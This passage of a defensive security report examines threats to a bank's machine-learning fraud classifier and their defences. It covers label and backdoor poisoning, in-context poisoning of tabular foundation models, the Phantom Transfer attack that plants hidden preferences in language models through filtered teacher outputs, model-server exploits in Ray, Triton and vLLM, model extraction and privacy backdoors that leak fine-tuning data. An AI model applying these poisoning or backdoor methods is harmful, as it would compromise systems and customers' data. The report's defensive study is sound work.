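*A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label Flipping Attacks* tested both attacks on real card payments from September 2013, poisoning 5% of the fraudulent training rows and 15% of the legitimate ones. A random forest performed best. Under backdoor poisoning, it scored 0.89 out of 1 for area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision at every level of recall. AdaBoost, another method that combines simple models, did worst when the attacker chose which labels to flip. At the example bank, though, 15% of legitimate payments would be about 1.5 million rows a month, far more than most attackers could add.

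### Poison in data written by a model

A bank with few labelled frauds may create artificial ones. Kühlem and colleagues used a common method called SMOTE, which creates a new fraud by choosing a point between a labelled fraud and one of the labelled frauds nearest to it. If some of those labels are false, SMOTE generates more mislabelled examples from them. A bank can also have a language model write scam messages or sample case summaries, or buy model-written ones from a vendor. Whoever writes that model's instructions then controls part of the training data.

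Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, showed that such text can change a model even if nobody can find anything wrong with it. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker tells a "teacher" model to feel warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom, and has it answer a large set of ordinary requests as briefly as possible.
2. The attacker deletes every answer that hints at the target, using about 100 search patterns and a language model that checks each answer three times.
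3. The victim fine-tunes a different model, the "student", on what is left.

The remaining answers look harmless, such as one that converts a temperature and another that rewrites a sentence about an engineer. But the students became much more likely to name the target when asked for their favourite country, leader or religion. The effect varied widely by model and target. In one set of tests, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on a Qwen model when the target was Ronald Reagan and 12% when it was Catholicism. For a Gemma model, the figures were 6% and 38%. Models trained on clean data scored zero. The researchers also made a version of the attack that worked only when the prompt contained a password.

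Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data before training, and none reliably stopped the attack. The 11 appear to include a control that deleted a random tenth of the data. In one defence, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what the target was, then had it remove suspicious examples. In another, a different model rewrote every answer. They also trained a classifier on known poisoned examples, but it identified which of five data sets an example came from only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Questioning the trained model sometimes exposed the attack, though less often when the attack depended on a password.

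The main experiments tested chat models using training data made up entirely of poisoned answers. A fraud classifier learns to give a label, so a message written by another model would be part of its input, not an answer to imitate. Nobody appears to have tested whether the attack works in that case. The risk is more direct for a model that writes case summaries. If the teacher favoured a certain payment company, the bank's model might pick up that preference from the teacher's summaries, even if they never mention the company.

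### Does the number of poison rows matter, or their share?

At the example bank, the 0.4% poison rate from the transformer experiments would mean poisoning 40,000 rows a month, while the attack in the worked example took only 250. Whether a large data set protects the bank depends on which figure is the better guide to how many rows an attacker needs.

A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that a large training set offers little protection. As Draganov and colleagues summarise it, a small fixed number of poisoned samples compromised language models whatever share of the training data they made up. Draganov and colleagues found, however, that the share did matter for their own attack. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both 40% poisoned. The attack also worked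 better when the poisoned examples answered more open-ended requests. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, the student model named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for answers to moderately open-ended ones.

Both findings could be right, because the attacks differ in how much clean data counteracts them. If a trigger never occurs in real payments, no clean rows counteract the poisoned ones. The attacker then needs only enough poisoned rows for the model to link the trigger to the attacker's chosen label, and that number needn't grow with the data set.

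If the trigger is a pattern that real customers and fraudsters already use, the attacker needs more poison rows as the training data grows. If the example bank trains on 12 similar months instead of one, it has 600 matching payments, 240 of them fraudulent, and the formula gives a minimum of more than 1,800 poison rows instead of more than 150. The required share stays at 0.0015%. Clean examples also dilute the main version of Phantom Transfer, which has no trigger and relies on a slight bias across many examples.

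This explanation is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it on a fraud model. The tabular studies report poison rates, which don't show whether an attacker would need 40,000 rows in ten million or only a few hundred. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that a large data set protects it. It is more useful to compare a supplier's rows with the genuine rows that look like them.

### Context rows as training data

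Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL make it harder to say what counts as training data, because they read the bank's labelled rows as context instead of training on them. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that TabPFN behaves as if it takes a vote among the context rows, giving the most weight to those that are similar to the new row by its own measure. TabICL behaves as if it averages the rows of each class and chooses the class whose average is closest to the new row. With either model, a false label in the context can affect the answer much as a false label in training data would.

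Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested the simplest version of this attack on 30 data sets with two possible labels. The attacker knows every field of the target row, the one the model is about to classify. They replace a random row of the context (at most 2,400 rows) with a copy of the target row that is identical except for its wrong label. Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows. The table shows how many previously correct predictions became wrong.

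| Model | One false copy | Three false copies | One false copy, card-payment data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 53% | 94% | 55% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 97% | 63% |
| Random forest | 98.7% | 99% | 100% |
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | 52% | 93% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% | 5% | 4% |

The wrong label causes the damage, since a copy with the right label changed almost no correct predictions. Performance on the other test rows hardly changed, so a bank that watched only overall results would miss the attack. The results varied widely between data sets, and on a few, one mislabeled copy had almost no effect on either foundation model.

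Despite its alarming figures, the card-payment test provides little evidence of how easily an attacker could get a fraudulent payment classified as legitimate. Of the 30 rows under attack, 25 were legitimate, so most of the flips turned a legitimate payment into a supposed fraud.

The random forest's last place can be explained by how its trees were trained. Each tree trains on a random sample that has about a 63% chance of including any given row, and Alparslan let the trees grow until they fitted their samples exactly. Well over half of the trees therefore predicted the false copy's label, which became the forest's majority vote. Logistic regression fits one weight to each field across the whole data set, so a single row has little influence.

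When one false copy changed TabPFN's prediction, the copy received 31% of the weight on average, usually too little to decide the prediction alone. Its presence also raised the weight of genuine rows with the same wrong label from 11% to 45%, giving that label a clear majority.

A backdoor can work through the context too. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* put ten triggered rows into a context of 2,000 network-traffic records. The trigger made TabPFN-2.5 classify 95.9% of attacks as harmless and made TabICL classify 99.7% as harmless. The fixed version of this trigger set fields to ten standard deviations above their average, which a range check should catch. The study reports 0% for XGBoost, but the researchers trained XGBoost on clean data, so this isn't evidence of resistance.

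The same study also tested an attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context. Filling as much as 20% of the context with rows close to the other class did not systematically reduce accuracy. This is mildly reassuring for a bank that has to select a million rows from ten million, though the study tested only one way of choosing the rows.

The EU's AI Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's learnable parameters, and input data as data from which a system produces an output. Alparslan notes that the context has features of both and leaves the legal question open. For security purposes, the bank can treat any labelled row that can change a score as training data. That also covers the prompts that Tan and colleagues filled with 20 similar past transactions. A system that looks up the most similar cases would always pick an exact copy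 of the payment it is scoring.

A false context row takes effect without retraining, so an attacker who can write to a live context table could add one just before a payment and delete it a moment later. A bank that fixes the context in advance can check it before use, as it would a training set.

### Write controls and lineage

The cheapest protection is to limit who can change a label. In the worked example, an insider needed to relabel only 16 frauds. If every change from fraud to legitimate requires a second person's approval, that insider needs an accomplice or a convincing excuse for each one. Contractors and vendors can deliver their rows to a separate store, and the bank can copy them after checking them. For a tabular foundation model, Alparslan recommends the same care over who can change the programs that assemble the context, because those people also control the model's input.

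Lineage records show where each row and label came from and who has changed them since. For synthetic data, they should include the model that generated the data and the instructions given to that model. If the context comes from a live table, the bank also has to save the rows used for each prediction, because the table may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

With these records, the bank can retrain the model without one supplier's data and compare the two versions. If all 250 poison rows came from one vendor, leaving that vendor out would raise the pattern's score from 6.7% back to 40%. The bank would see a cluster of known frauds that the retrained model blocks and the original passes. A bank with 20 suppliers would need 20 extra training runs, which is manageable for small adapters but takes a lot of compute for full fine-tuning. The comparison fails if the attacker has spread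 the rows across several suppliers.

### Duplicate checks and statistical filters

If the 250 poison rows are identical, removing duplicates leaves one of them. The score is then 20 in 51, or 39%, and the bank still blocks the payments. Kühlem and colleagues say the same about their own attack, and also ran a version in which the rows differed in most other fields. An attacker who expects duplicates to be removed will also vary the rows.

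For a tabular foundation model, the bank can compare each payment with the rows in the model's context just before scoring it. In Alparslan's experiment, this check found every false copy but also flagged an average of 2% of ordinary rows. On the card data, it flagged only about 0.1%. At the example bank, the average rate would mean 200,000 alarms a month, and the card-data rate would mean about 10,000. The check also misses rows that are similar to the payment but not copies of it.

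Statistical filters look for training rows that stand out in less obvious ways. Spectral Signatures, for example, searches a trained model's internal representations for rows that lie unusually far along one direction. It was the most successful defence tested in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, but an attacker who prepared for it evaded it in most cases. The CatBack attack evaded it more than 78% of the time, even in the settings least favourable to the attacker.

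Filters can also do harm. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* notes that most existing defences for models that predict numbers require the user to know in advance what share of the data is poisoned, which a bank has no way of knowing. In some tests, the defended model performed worse than one with no defence.

### Trusted holdout data

A trusted holdout set contains payments labeled by people who can't write to the training data. Without this separation, an insider could relabel both the training and validation payments and make the poisoned model look correct.

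Overall recall on this set will reveal indiscriminate poisoning, but the 20 extra frauds missed in the worked example would be too few to distinguish from chance variation. A better test is to run last month's model and the new one on the same trusted payments and list the frauds that only the old model blocked. The list would include all 20, and an investigator might notice what they have in common. If the trusted set held only a tenth of the month's frauds, the list would include only about two of them, which would be easy to overlook among ordinary changes between versions.

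The bank can also start from errors on trusted data and search for the training rows that most influence them. DUTI, one of the older defences described in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, works this way. Neither method finds a backdoor with an invented trigger, because no trusted payment contains the trigger.

### Training on separate partitions

The bank can limit the influence of any one training row instead of using the defences above to look for poisoned rows. It splits the training data into k separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote on every payment. It assigns each row to a part based on the row's own contents, without using its label or any other row.

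Adding a row, deleting one or changing its label then affects one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose that a models vote for the winning decision and b for the other. If the attacker has made at most r such changes, they can't have altered the outcome as long as

a − b > 2r

The factor of two arises because each changed vote subtracts one from one side and adds one to the other. Changing a row's other fields may move it to a different part, which counts as two changes. The guarantee holds whichever rows the attacker chooses, provided the attacker can't influence any randomness in training.

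With 101 models, the insider who changes 16 labels can't have decided any vote in which at least 67 models agreed. Protecting against 250 added rows requires a margin of more than 500 votes, so the bank would need at least 501 models, all in agreement. Each would train on about 20 frauds.

A decision covered by the guarantee is stable but can still be wrong. The pattern in the worked example occurs in only 20 frauds. Spread over 101 parts, they would reach at most 20 of the models, and the rest would train on no frauds with that pattern. Unless the other models learned to flag such frauds from similar payments, the vote would classify them as legitimate even without an attack. Partitioning therefore suits common kinds of fraud better than the rare patterns that a careful attacker would choose.

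Splitting by source can be more practical. If all of a vendor's rows go into one part, the vendor controls only one vote, whether it sends 250 false rows or 250,000. The bank can do the same with contractors or investigators, as long as each part still contains enough fraud to train a useful model. Storing 101 adapters the size of Mastercard's would take only about 12 gigabytes, but the bank would have to score every payment 101 times.

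The parts also have to be completely separate. For one of their models, Kühlem and colleagues replaced each make of car with its fraud rate in the training data. If a bank calculates a figure like that from all its rows before splitting them, a single false label can affect every model, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also doesn't cover a backdoor in the base model, which all the voting models share.

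## Hosting exposure: the model server and what its answers reveal

Even with sound weights and clean training data, the example bank's classifier can be attacked through its model server, the program that keeps the weights in memory, receives payments from the bank's other systems and returns scores. An attacker can take over the server and everything on it, or just learn from its answers. Patches and firewalls help against a takeover but do little against the second attack, because the attacker sends only payments or messages that the bank has to accept.

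### What the server holds

An intruder on the server can copy the adapter and combine it with the public base model to get a working copy of the classifier. The server receives the customer's details and recent history with every payment, and a language model that reviews cases receives even more. Naik and colleagues list document extracts, dispute comments and login or location evidence among the contents of fraud prompts, along with the bank's own policies and list of risk factors. To save time, language model servers store text they have already processed in a processed form, and some setups spread this cache to disk and to other machines. Customer data can therefore remain in places that the bank doesn't think of as databases.

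The logs may be more useful to a fraudster than the adapter is. A month of logs could contain 10 million payments with their exact scores, which would be well suited to training a surrogate model. The server also holds credentials for the systems that supply customer histories and store models.

### How outsiders reach a model server

A model server usually accepts more than scoring requests. A management interface lets engineers start jobs or load models, and some servers can load a new adapter while running. A model too big for one machine runs on several, which exchange data over separate network links. Developers often build these interfaces for a trusted internal network and don't require passwords. One wrong firewall or cloud setting can expose them to the internet.

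Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines, and anyone who can reach its job interface can tell it to run a program. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), from the security company Oligo, reports a campaign that used this interface to install cryptocurrency-mining software. The attackers used Ray's scheduler to run their code on every machine in a cluster. They also searched for cloud credentials, and they held processor use to about 60% so that the owners would be less likely to notice.

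Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when they first investigated. The count includes honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and only a portion of the servers had confirmed weaknesses or intruders. Updating Ray does not fix the problem, because its maintainers consider the behaviour part of the design and tell users to isolate the cluster themselves.

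### Flaws in vLLM and Triton

Other servers had programming errors that let attackers in through interfaces that were supposed to be open. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's server for running models from many frameworks. The chain began with an error message that revealed the name of a private block of memory. An attacker could give that name back to Triton as if it were their own shared memory, then read and change its contents. From there they could take control of the server without a password. Wiz lists stolen models, intercepted data and altered answers among the possible results.

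Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fix on 4 August. During those 81 days, a bank could protect itself only by limiting who could reach the server. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes another way to run code on Triton without a password, demonstrated at the hacking contest Pwn2Own.

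The fraud system that Naik and colleagues describe uses vLLM, a popular server for language models. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* describes a vLLM flaw that let anyone with access to the affected interface crash the server and possibly run code on it. Another flaw made the server reveal a memory address when it received a malformed image. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-22778*, this leak cut the guesses needed to locate the server's data in memory from 4 billion to about eight, and an attacker could combine it with a flaw in an image decoder to run code. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* reports that a malicious video link could trigger the attack. A fraud service that accepts only text or table rows may not expose the vulnerable part.

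Two more OSV entries, *PYSEC-2026-567* and *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), matter mainly to banks that run vLLM across several machines. The second affects only an older engine that has been off by default since version 0.8.0.

| Software | Affected versions | What the attacker has to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | All, if exposed | The job interface |
| Triton | Before 25.07 | The server, without a password |
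| vLLM, unsafe data loading | 0.10.2 and 0.11.0 | The vulnerable interface, as any permitted user |
| vLLM, images and video | 0.8.3 up to the fix in 0.14.1 | An interface that accepts images or video |
| vLLM, first multi-machine flaw | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | The links between machines |
| vLLM, second multi-machine flaw | Those using the older engine | A neighbouring network |

A bank can also let an attacker in by downloading a model. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a malicious Hugging Face model that could run code on vLLM before version 0.22.0. None of these vLLM and Triton reports gives the number of exposed servers, and OX Security's figure of over 3 million vLLM downloads a month measures only popularity.

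### Who runs the server

The bank can run the server itself, hand its own model to a cloud company that runs the server (a managed endpoint), or send its data to a vendor that runs the vendor's model.

| | Self-hosting | Managed endpoint | Vendor's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the payments | The bank's administrators | Also the cloud company, unless the hardware prevents it | The vendor and its suppliers |
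| Who can replace the model | The bank's engineers | The bank's engineers and the cloud company | The vendor, perhaps without notice |
| Who patches the server | The bank | Mostly the cloud company | The vendor |
| Can the bank check the weights? | Yes, at every load | Before upload, and later if the service allows it | No |

Self-hosting gives the bank the most control, but that control helps little if the bank takes months to install a patch. A small bank without a team to watch for flaws in vLLM may be safer with a managed endpoint. If the bank uses a hosted tabular foundation model, it must send the vendor labelled context rows as well as the payment to be scored. The vendor then holds a sample of the bank's confirmed frauds, which a thief could use to build a surrogate model.

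### Replacing a model after approval

Suppose the example bank approves an adapter in March, and in April someone replaces the file with one that misses 50 chosen frauds a month. The server loads it under the same name at the next restart, and monthly totals won't reveal the change. If many adapters share one base model, the attacker may be able to do this without altering a file, by changing the setting that matches each task with its adapter.

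Load-time verification prevents the server from using an unapproved file. The release team signs a list of checksums for the base model, adapter, tokenizer and configuration, including the threshold and task settings, and the server does not start if anything differs. The signing key has to stay off the server, since otherwise an intruder could approve their own adapter. Because the server checks the files only when it loads them, an intruder who can write to its memory, as in the Triton attack, can change the answers without changing any file on disk.

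The bank can also send the server the same 1,000 test payments every hour and compare the scores with those recorded at approval. A retrained adapter would probably shift most scores slightly, even if few decisions changed. The bank has to allow for small differences caused by hardware and how the server groups requests, so a very careful edit might go undetected. With a vendor's API this is almost the only check available, but the vendor could recognise the test payments.

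Confidential computing protects the bank from whoever runs the machine. The processor encrypts the model's memory so the cloud company's administrators can't read it. At startup, the hardware computes a checksum of the software it will run and signs the checksum with a key built into the chip. The bank keeps the adapter encrypted and releases the decryption key only after checking the signed checksum, a step called remote attestation. The approved software must then verify the model files, or it could load the wrong adapter.

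Confidential computing doesn't fix flaws in the server software. An attacker who breaks in through a vLLM flaw runs code inside the protected memory and can read any data vLLM can access.

### What approve or decline tells a fraudster

An attacker who can't get into the server can still study its answers. A fraudster with a stolen card usually learns only whether a payment went through, and even that can mislead. If the example bank releases 5% of blocked payments at random to learn their true labels, 300 of the 4,300 frauds that pass each month are payments it would otherwise have blocked.

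Repeated attempts can still reveal the amount above which the classifier blocks a transfer. Suppose it passes a transfer of €1 from an account and blocks one of €1,000. A fraudster who always tries the middle of the remaining range could find the limit to within about €1 in ten attempts, if nothing else changed. But each attempt becomes part of the account's history, and the bank may freeze the account after the first decline. The next stolen account has a different limit because it belongs to a customer with other habits.

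A fraudster can also simply keep trying instead of probing the model. A fraud at the example bank has a 40% chance of passing, so if each card is good for one attempt, a fraudster who learns nothing needs 2.5 cards per success on average. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) cites a range of 1,000 to 100,000 queries per altered image for attacks that use only a model's answers. At the bank, 1,000 test frauds would lose 600 cards to declines. If what the fraudster learned raised the pass rate from 40% to 90%, each later success would need about 1.4 fewer cards. It would take some 430 more successes to make up for the 600 lost cards, and the bank may have retrained the model by then.

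This assumes that the attacker earns nothing from the tests. But a large gang can learn from thefts it would have attempted anyway. A gang responsible for a tenth of the bank's fraud gets 1,000 answers a month at no extra cost.

### Copying the classifier from its answers

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers. Someone who sees only approvals and declines cannot build an exact copy, because each answer carries at most one bit. At 16 bits per weight, an adapter the size of Mastercard's holds 968 million bits, and the example bank takes about 97 months to handle that many payments. Answers to ordinary payments carry much less than one bit because nearly all of them are "approved". With 0.25% of payments blocked, the average answer carries about 0.025 bits.

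A surrogate doesn't have to be exact, only good enough to predict which frauds will pass. How many answers this takes depends on the model and on what the answers contain. Suppose the bank used logistic regression with 100 fields:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + b

An attacker who could choose the fields and see the exact score p would need 101 answers to solve for the 101 unknown numbers. If each answer revealed only one bit, learning each number to ten bits would take at least 1,010 payments, and probably many more. Larger models are harder to copy. Feng and Tramèr note in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) that exact extraction methods work only on small networks and require very precise outputs.

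Scores also help a fraudster get a single payment through. If they change the amount and the score drops from 30% to 20%, they know the change helped, even though the bank would have blocked both payments. If they saw only approve-or-decline answers, they would have noticed no difference. A score can leak through an error message, a log or a page meant for investigators.

Merchants may see more than cardholders do, such as a reason for each decline or a risk score from their payment provider. A dishonest merchant, or a criminal who has taken over a merchant's account, can also choose the amount and timing of test payments. A merchant that pays itself gets most of the money back, so each test costs little more than the fees. The merchant still can't choose the customer history that the bank adds. Providers differ in what they show merchants, so the bank has to find out what its own merchants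 can see.

### Whether public base weights make evasion easier

If the base model is public, a fraudster can download it, use it as a surrogate and look for evasive inputs without sending the bank any payments. Arakelyan and colleagues tested whether such inputs also work on fine-tuned models, using image classifiers. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public base models and made about 20,000 comparisons between surrogates and targets.

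Their simplest attack uses only the base model B. It searches for an altered image x′ that maximises

1 − cos(B(x), B(x′))

while changing no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The cosine measures how similar the base model's internal representations of the two images are, so the attack makes the altered image look as different as possible to the model and almost unchanged to a person. It needs no labels and no knowledge of the victim's task.

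This attack came close to attacks with full access to the target. It also did much better than one that relied on the target's answers, but that result is less impressive because the answer-based attack was limited to ten queries per image. In a more informative test, an attacker with only the base weights did at least as well on average as one who knew the training data and every setting but had to use a model with different final weights.

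Training all of the target's weights made attacks from fine-tuned surrogates much less effective, while targets with only new final layers remained easy to attack. The base-only attack stayed effective in both cases. Arakelyan and colleagues did not test LoRA, which changes more of the model's behaviour than new final layers do but leaves the base weights frozen. They also cite work showing that predicting whether a particular altered input will transfer is nearly impossible. That unpredictability matters more to a fraudster, who may lose a card with each failed attempt, than to a researcher measuring average success.

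*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) notes that earlier attacks of this kind could make a model wrong but couldn't control which wrong answer it gave, and aims to add that ability. A fraudster doesn't need it against a classifier with only two classes, because the only wrong answer for a fraud is "legitimate".

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested evasion attacks on tabular data about loans, phishing addresses and hospital patients. The attacks could change several fields at once but had to obey the rules of the data. For example, a salary couldn't be negative. The table shows the share of loan cases in the attacked class that each model still classified correctly. VIME and STG are conventional neural networks for tables.

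| Attack built on | Against XGBoost | Against TabPFN | Against TabICL | Against STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.9% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| The target itself | 10.3% | 9.2% | 10.1% | 52.6% |
| TabPFN | 32.7% | 9.2% | 22.7% | 65.0% |
| XGBoost | 10.3% | 28.8% | 29.7% | 63.8% |
| VIME | 10.2% | 9.9% | 8.8% | 62.1% |

TabPFN is a useful surrogate, since attacks built on it cut XGBoost's recall by more than half. But attacks built on VIME, which the attacker would have to train, worked better against every target in the table except TabPFN itself, against which the two surrogates worked about equally well. An attacker using TabPFN also needs labelled rows to fill its context. When Djilani and colleagues gave the surrogate only some of the target's rows, or other rows from the same source, the attack often worked about as well as with the exact context.

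So the claim is strongest for language models that read text, where the fraudster controls most of the input and most of the classifier's behavior comes from the base model. It is weaker for transaction tables, where the attacker mainly lacks data resembling the bank's, and public weights don't supply it. Even the least informed attacker in the Italian poisoning study had such data. Nobody appears to have measured transfer from a public base model to a fine-tuned payment classifier.

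The bank can also use its knowledge of the base model. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of speech recognition, generates evasive inputs against the public base and adds them to the fine-tuning data with the correct labels. This method protected the private model against attacks built on the base model substantially better than ordinary adversarial training did. It is also simpler, because the base doesn't change during training. Djilani and colleagues used a similar method with tabular foundation models, adding altered rows to the context. On the loan data, the share of attacked cases classified correctly rose from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. Neither result shows how many honest payments a fraud model trained this way would block.

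### Finding out who was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. The attack relies on a model being more confident about examples it was trained on. A positive answer could reveal that someone is the bank's customer or, if the bank trained a model only on disputed payments, that they reported a fraud.

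A malicious publisher can enlarge this difference with a privacy backdoor, which makes a base model leak the data that a later user trains it on. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, describe an attacker who has a list of records and wants to know which of them a victim will use. For language models, the attacker trains the base to minimise

α × (average error on ordinary text) + (1 − α) × (average error on the listed records)

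The released model has therefore memorised the whole list. The victim's fine-tuning reinforces the records in the victim's data, while the model gradually forgets the others. The attacker then measures the fine-tuned model's confidence in each record.

The table shows the share of training records that the attack correctly identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the records that weren't in the training data. Except for the clinical notes, the tests used small language models and personal details that the researchers had mixed into ordinary text, with ten copies of each detail.

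| Test | Clean base model | Backdoored base model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details, all weights trained | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Invented patients in clinical notes | 2.4% | 93.3% |
| Personal details, LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| Personal details, LoRA on a base stored at 4 bits | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Personal details, only the five highest probabilities visible | 2.8% | 44.8% |

The chance that an accusation is right also depends on how many people on the attacker's list are in the training data. Suppose the bank trained on 10 of the 1,000 people listed. At the 87.4% rate, the attack finds about nine of them and wrongly accuses about ten others, so 47% of its accusations are right. That falls to 25% with LoRA and a backdoored base, and to about 5% with the clean model.

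This would be harder with a fraud classifier, because the attacker would have to see its confidence scores and reproduce the customer history behind each payment. A language model whose probabilities outsiders can see is much more exposed.

### Weights that store training records

Feng and Tramèr went further and built weights that store whole training records. Their trap is a unit that computes h = max(0, w · x + b), with w and b set so that very few inputs make it positive. When a training record x does so, the update changes w in proportion to x and changes b by the same factor. Anyone who has both the published and the fine-tuned weights can therefore recover the record:

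x = (change in w) / (change in b)

The attacker also connects the trap to very large weights. The first update then pushes the trap so far down that it never activates again, so later updates don't overwrite the record. The researchers recovered dozens of training examples from image and text classifiers this way.

This trap is less reliable against a two-class fraud classifier than against a model with many classes, because it closes properly only if the model misclassifies the record it captures. For C equally likely classes, the probability of that is 1 − 1/C, which is 99.9% with 1,000 classes but 50% with two. Traps that stay open can ruin the model, so the researchers mostly used fewer traps than there were classes. The attack is also designed for a victim who trains every weight. Training only an adapter leaves the trap's weights frozen, though the researchers didn't test whether an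 attacker could redesign the trap for LoRA.

If the attacker can only send queries, the results are more limited. Feng and Tramèr could tell with certainty whether one chosen record was in the training data. They also rebuilt a captured image from a toy network with fewer than 10,000 queries, but they could send any numbers as input, which a payment system doesn't allow.

Language models that return text can leak more. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the publisher trains the base model to repeat its training inputs when it receives a secret instruction. After the victim fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat the victim's inputs. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 inputs word for word, and 94.9% when the attacker knew which words the inputs started with. One of the two data sets contained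 questions about finance.

Longer fine-tuning could make the leak worse. Testing the model with similar instructions could reveal the backdoor, unless the publisher chose a meaningless string as the secret instruction.

The attack depends on fine-tuning that also trains the model to predict its inputs, which is the default in several popular toolkits. A bank can remove this cause, with little downside, by training only on the desired outputs. A fraud classifier that learns only labels and returns only scores doesn't have this problem. Li and colleagues point out that random strings such as card numbers are also hard to capture with a backdoor in the weights.

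### Rate limits and coarse answers

Rate limits work best against attacks that need many answers:

| Attack | Answers needed from the bank's model | What they must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion built on the public base | None before the fraud itself | Nothing |
| Evasion from answers alone | 1,000 to 100,000 per input, for images | A decision or a score |
| Membership test with a privacy backdoor | About one per record | A precise confidence |
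| Rebuilding a stored record | Up to 10,000, for a toy network | Precise outputs |
| Repeating the training inputs | About 100,000 | Text |

The last figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who took 2,000 samples for each of at least 50 possible opening words. At the 3,600 requests an hour that Naik and colleagues measured, that sampling would occupy the server for 28 hours, so even a generous limit per user would stop it. A limit per card does little against a fraudster who uses each card once. The bank would have to count attempts by device, merchant or payee, and some honest customers who mistype their details would also reach the limit.

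Coarse answers don't reduce recall, because the bank still uses the exact score to decide and only hides it from others. They make it harder to copy the classifier and to test whether a record was in its training data. They don't stop evasion attacks developed on the public base model. Hiding only some of the probabilities may not be enough, since Wen and colleagues still found 44.8% of the records when they could see only the top five.

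### Differentially private training and its cost

Differentially private training adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record, even with the weights in hand. The guarantee compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For any set of possible results S,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If we ignore δ, the formula limits membership inference. An attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can identify at most e^ε × 1% of the true members, which is 2.7% for ε = 1, 7.4% for ε = 2 and 55% for ε = 4. At ε = 8, the limit is practically 100%.

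Many users have accepted ε values of 8 or more because real attacks had always extracted much less than the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is unsafe with an untrusted base model. Their backdoor concentrated the effect of one record on a few weights, and the measured leak came close to the limit. A bank that can't vouch for the model's publisher should therefore choose ε as if an attack could reach that limit.

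None of these studies measured how much private training reduces fraud recall. There is good reason to expect a large reduction, because the method limits how much a model can learn from any one record, and fraud patterns often appear in very few records. A pattern that occurs in 20 frauds a month has to stand out from noise strong enough to hide one of them. For the example bank, each percentage point of lost recall would let through another 100 frauds a month. The bank can measure the loss by training the same adapter with and without privacy and comparing how many frauds each version catches while blocking the same number of honest payments.

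## Limiting the damage, and what a bank must be able to show

The example bank can verify its files, scan its base model, check its labels and patch its server, and still run a classifier that somebody has tampered with. It therefore needs containment, which limits its losses if that happens. It also needs assurance, which is evidence that justifies relying on the model, such as validation results and records of who changed the training data.

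The expected loss is the chance that someone has compromised the model multiplied by the loss if they have. Assurance lowers the chance, and containment lowers the loss. Even with extensive assurance, the bank still needs containment because it doesn't know the chance of compromise well. A clean scan means much less if the publisher prepared for the scanner, but a cap on payments works equally well in either case.

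Containment has gaps too. A cap on transfers doesn't prevent the theft of customer data or stop a damaged model from blocking honest customers' payments. It also isn't evidence that the model is good at finding fraud.

### Amount and velocity limits

The simplest containment is a set of rules that the bank applies whatever the model's score is. An amount limit caps a single payment, and a velocity limit caps the number or total value of payments in a given period. Suppose a fraudster controls A accounts, each can send at most L a day, and the attack runs for T days before somebody stops it. The loss can't exceed

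A × L × T

The bank can work this out without knowing anything about the model.

Suppose a backdoor lets through 200 frauds a month of €500 each, all from different accounts, for a total of €100,000. If customers must confirm through a separate channel before sending a new payee more than €300 in the first 30 days, a fraudster who can't fake the confirmation gets at most €60,000. If the bank also holds further payments to a new payee once its customers have sent that payee €2,000, and the fraudster uses only ten payees, the total falls to €20,000. The fraudster can get around these limits with more accounts and payees, but has to obtain them first. The limits also inconvenience honest customers, since anyone sending a €450 rental deposit to a new payee would have to confirm it.

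The rules should use figures from the bank's own ledger. If a rule depends on a merchant name that a corrupted language model supplies, the attacker can defeat the rule and the scorer together. The bank also can't exempt payments with very low fraud scores from the rules, because a backdoor produces low scores.

### Reviewing 1% of approved payments

Limits reduce the loss but don't reveal the attack. To find frauds that the model passes, investigators can check a random sample of approved payments. If they review a share q of these payments and recognise a share s of the frauds they see, the chance of finding at least one of n triggered frauds is

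1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ

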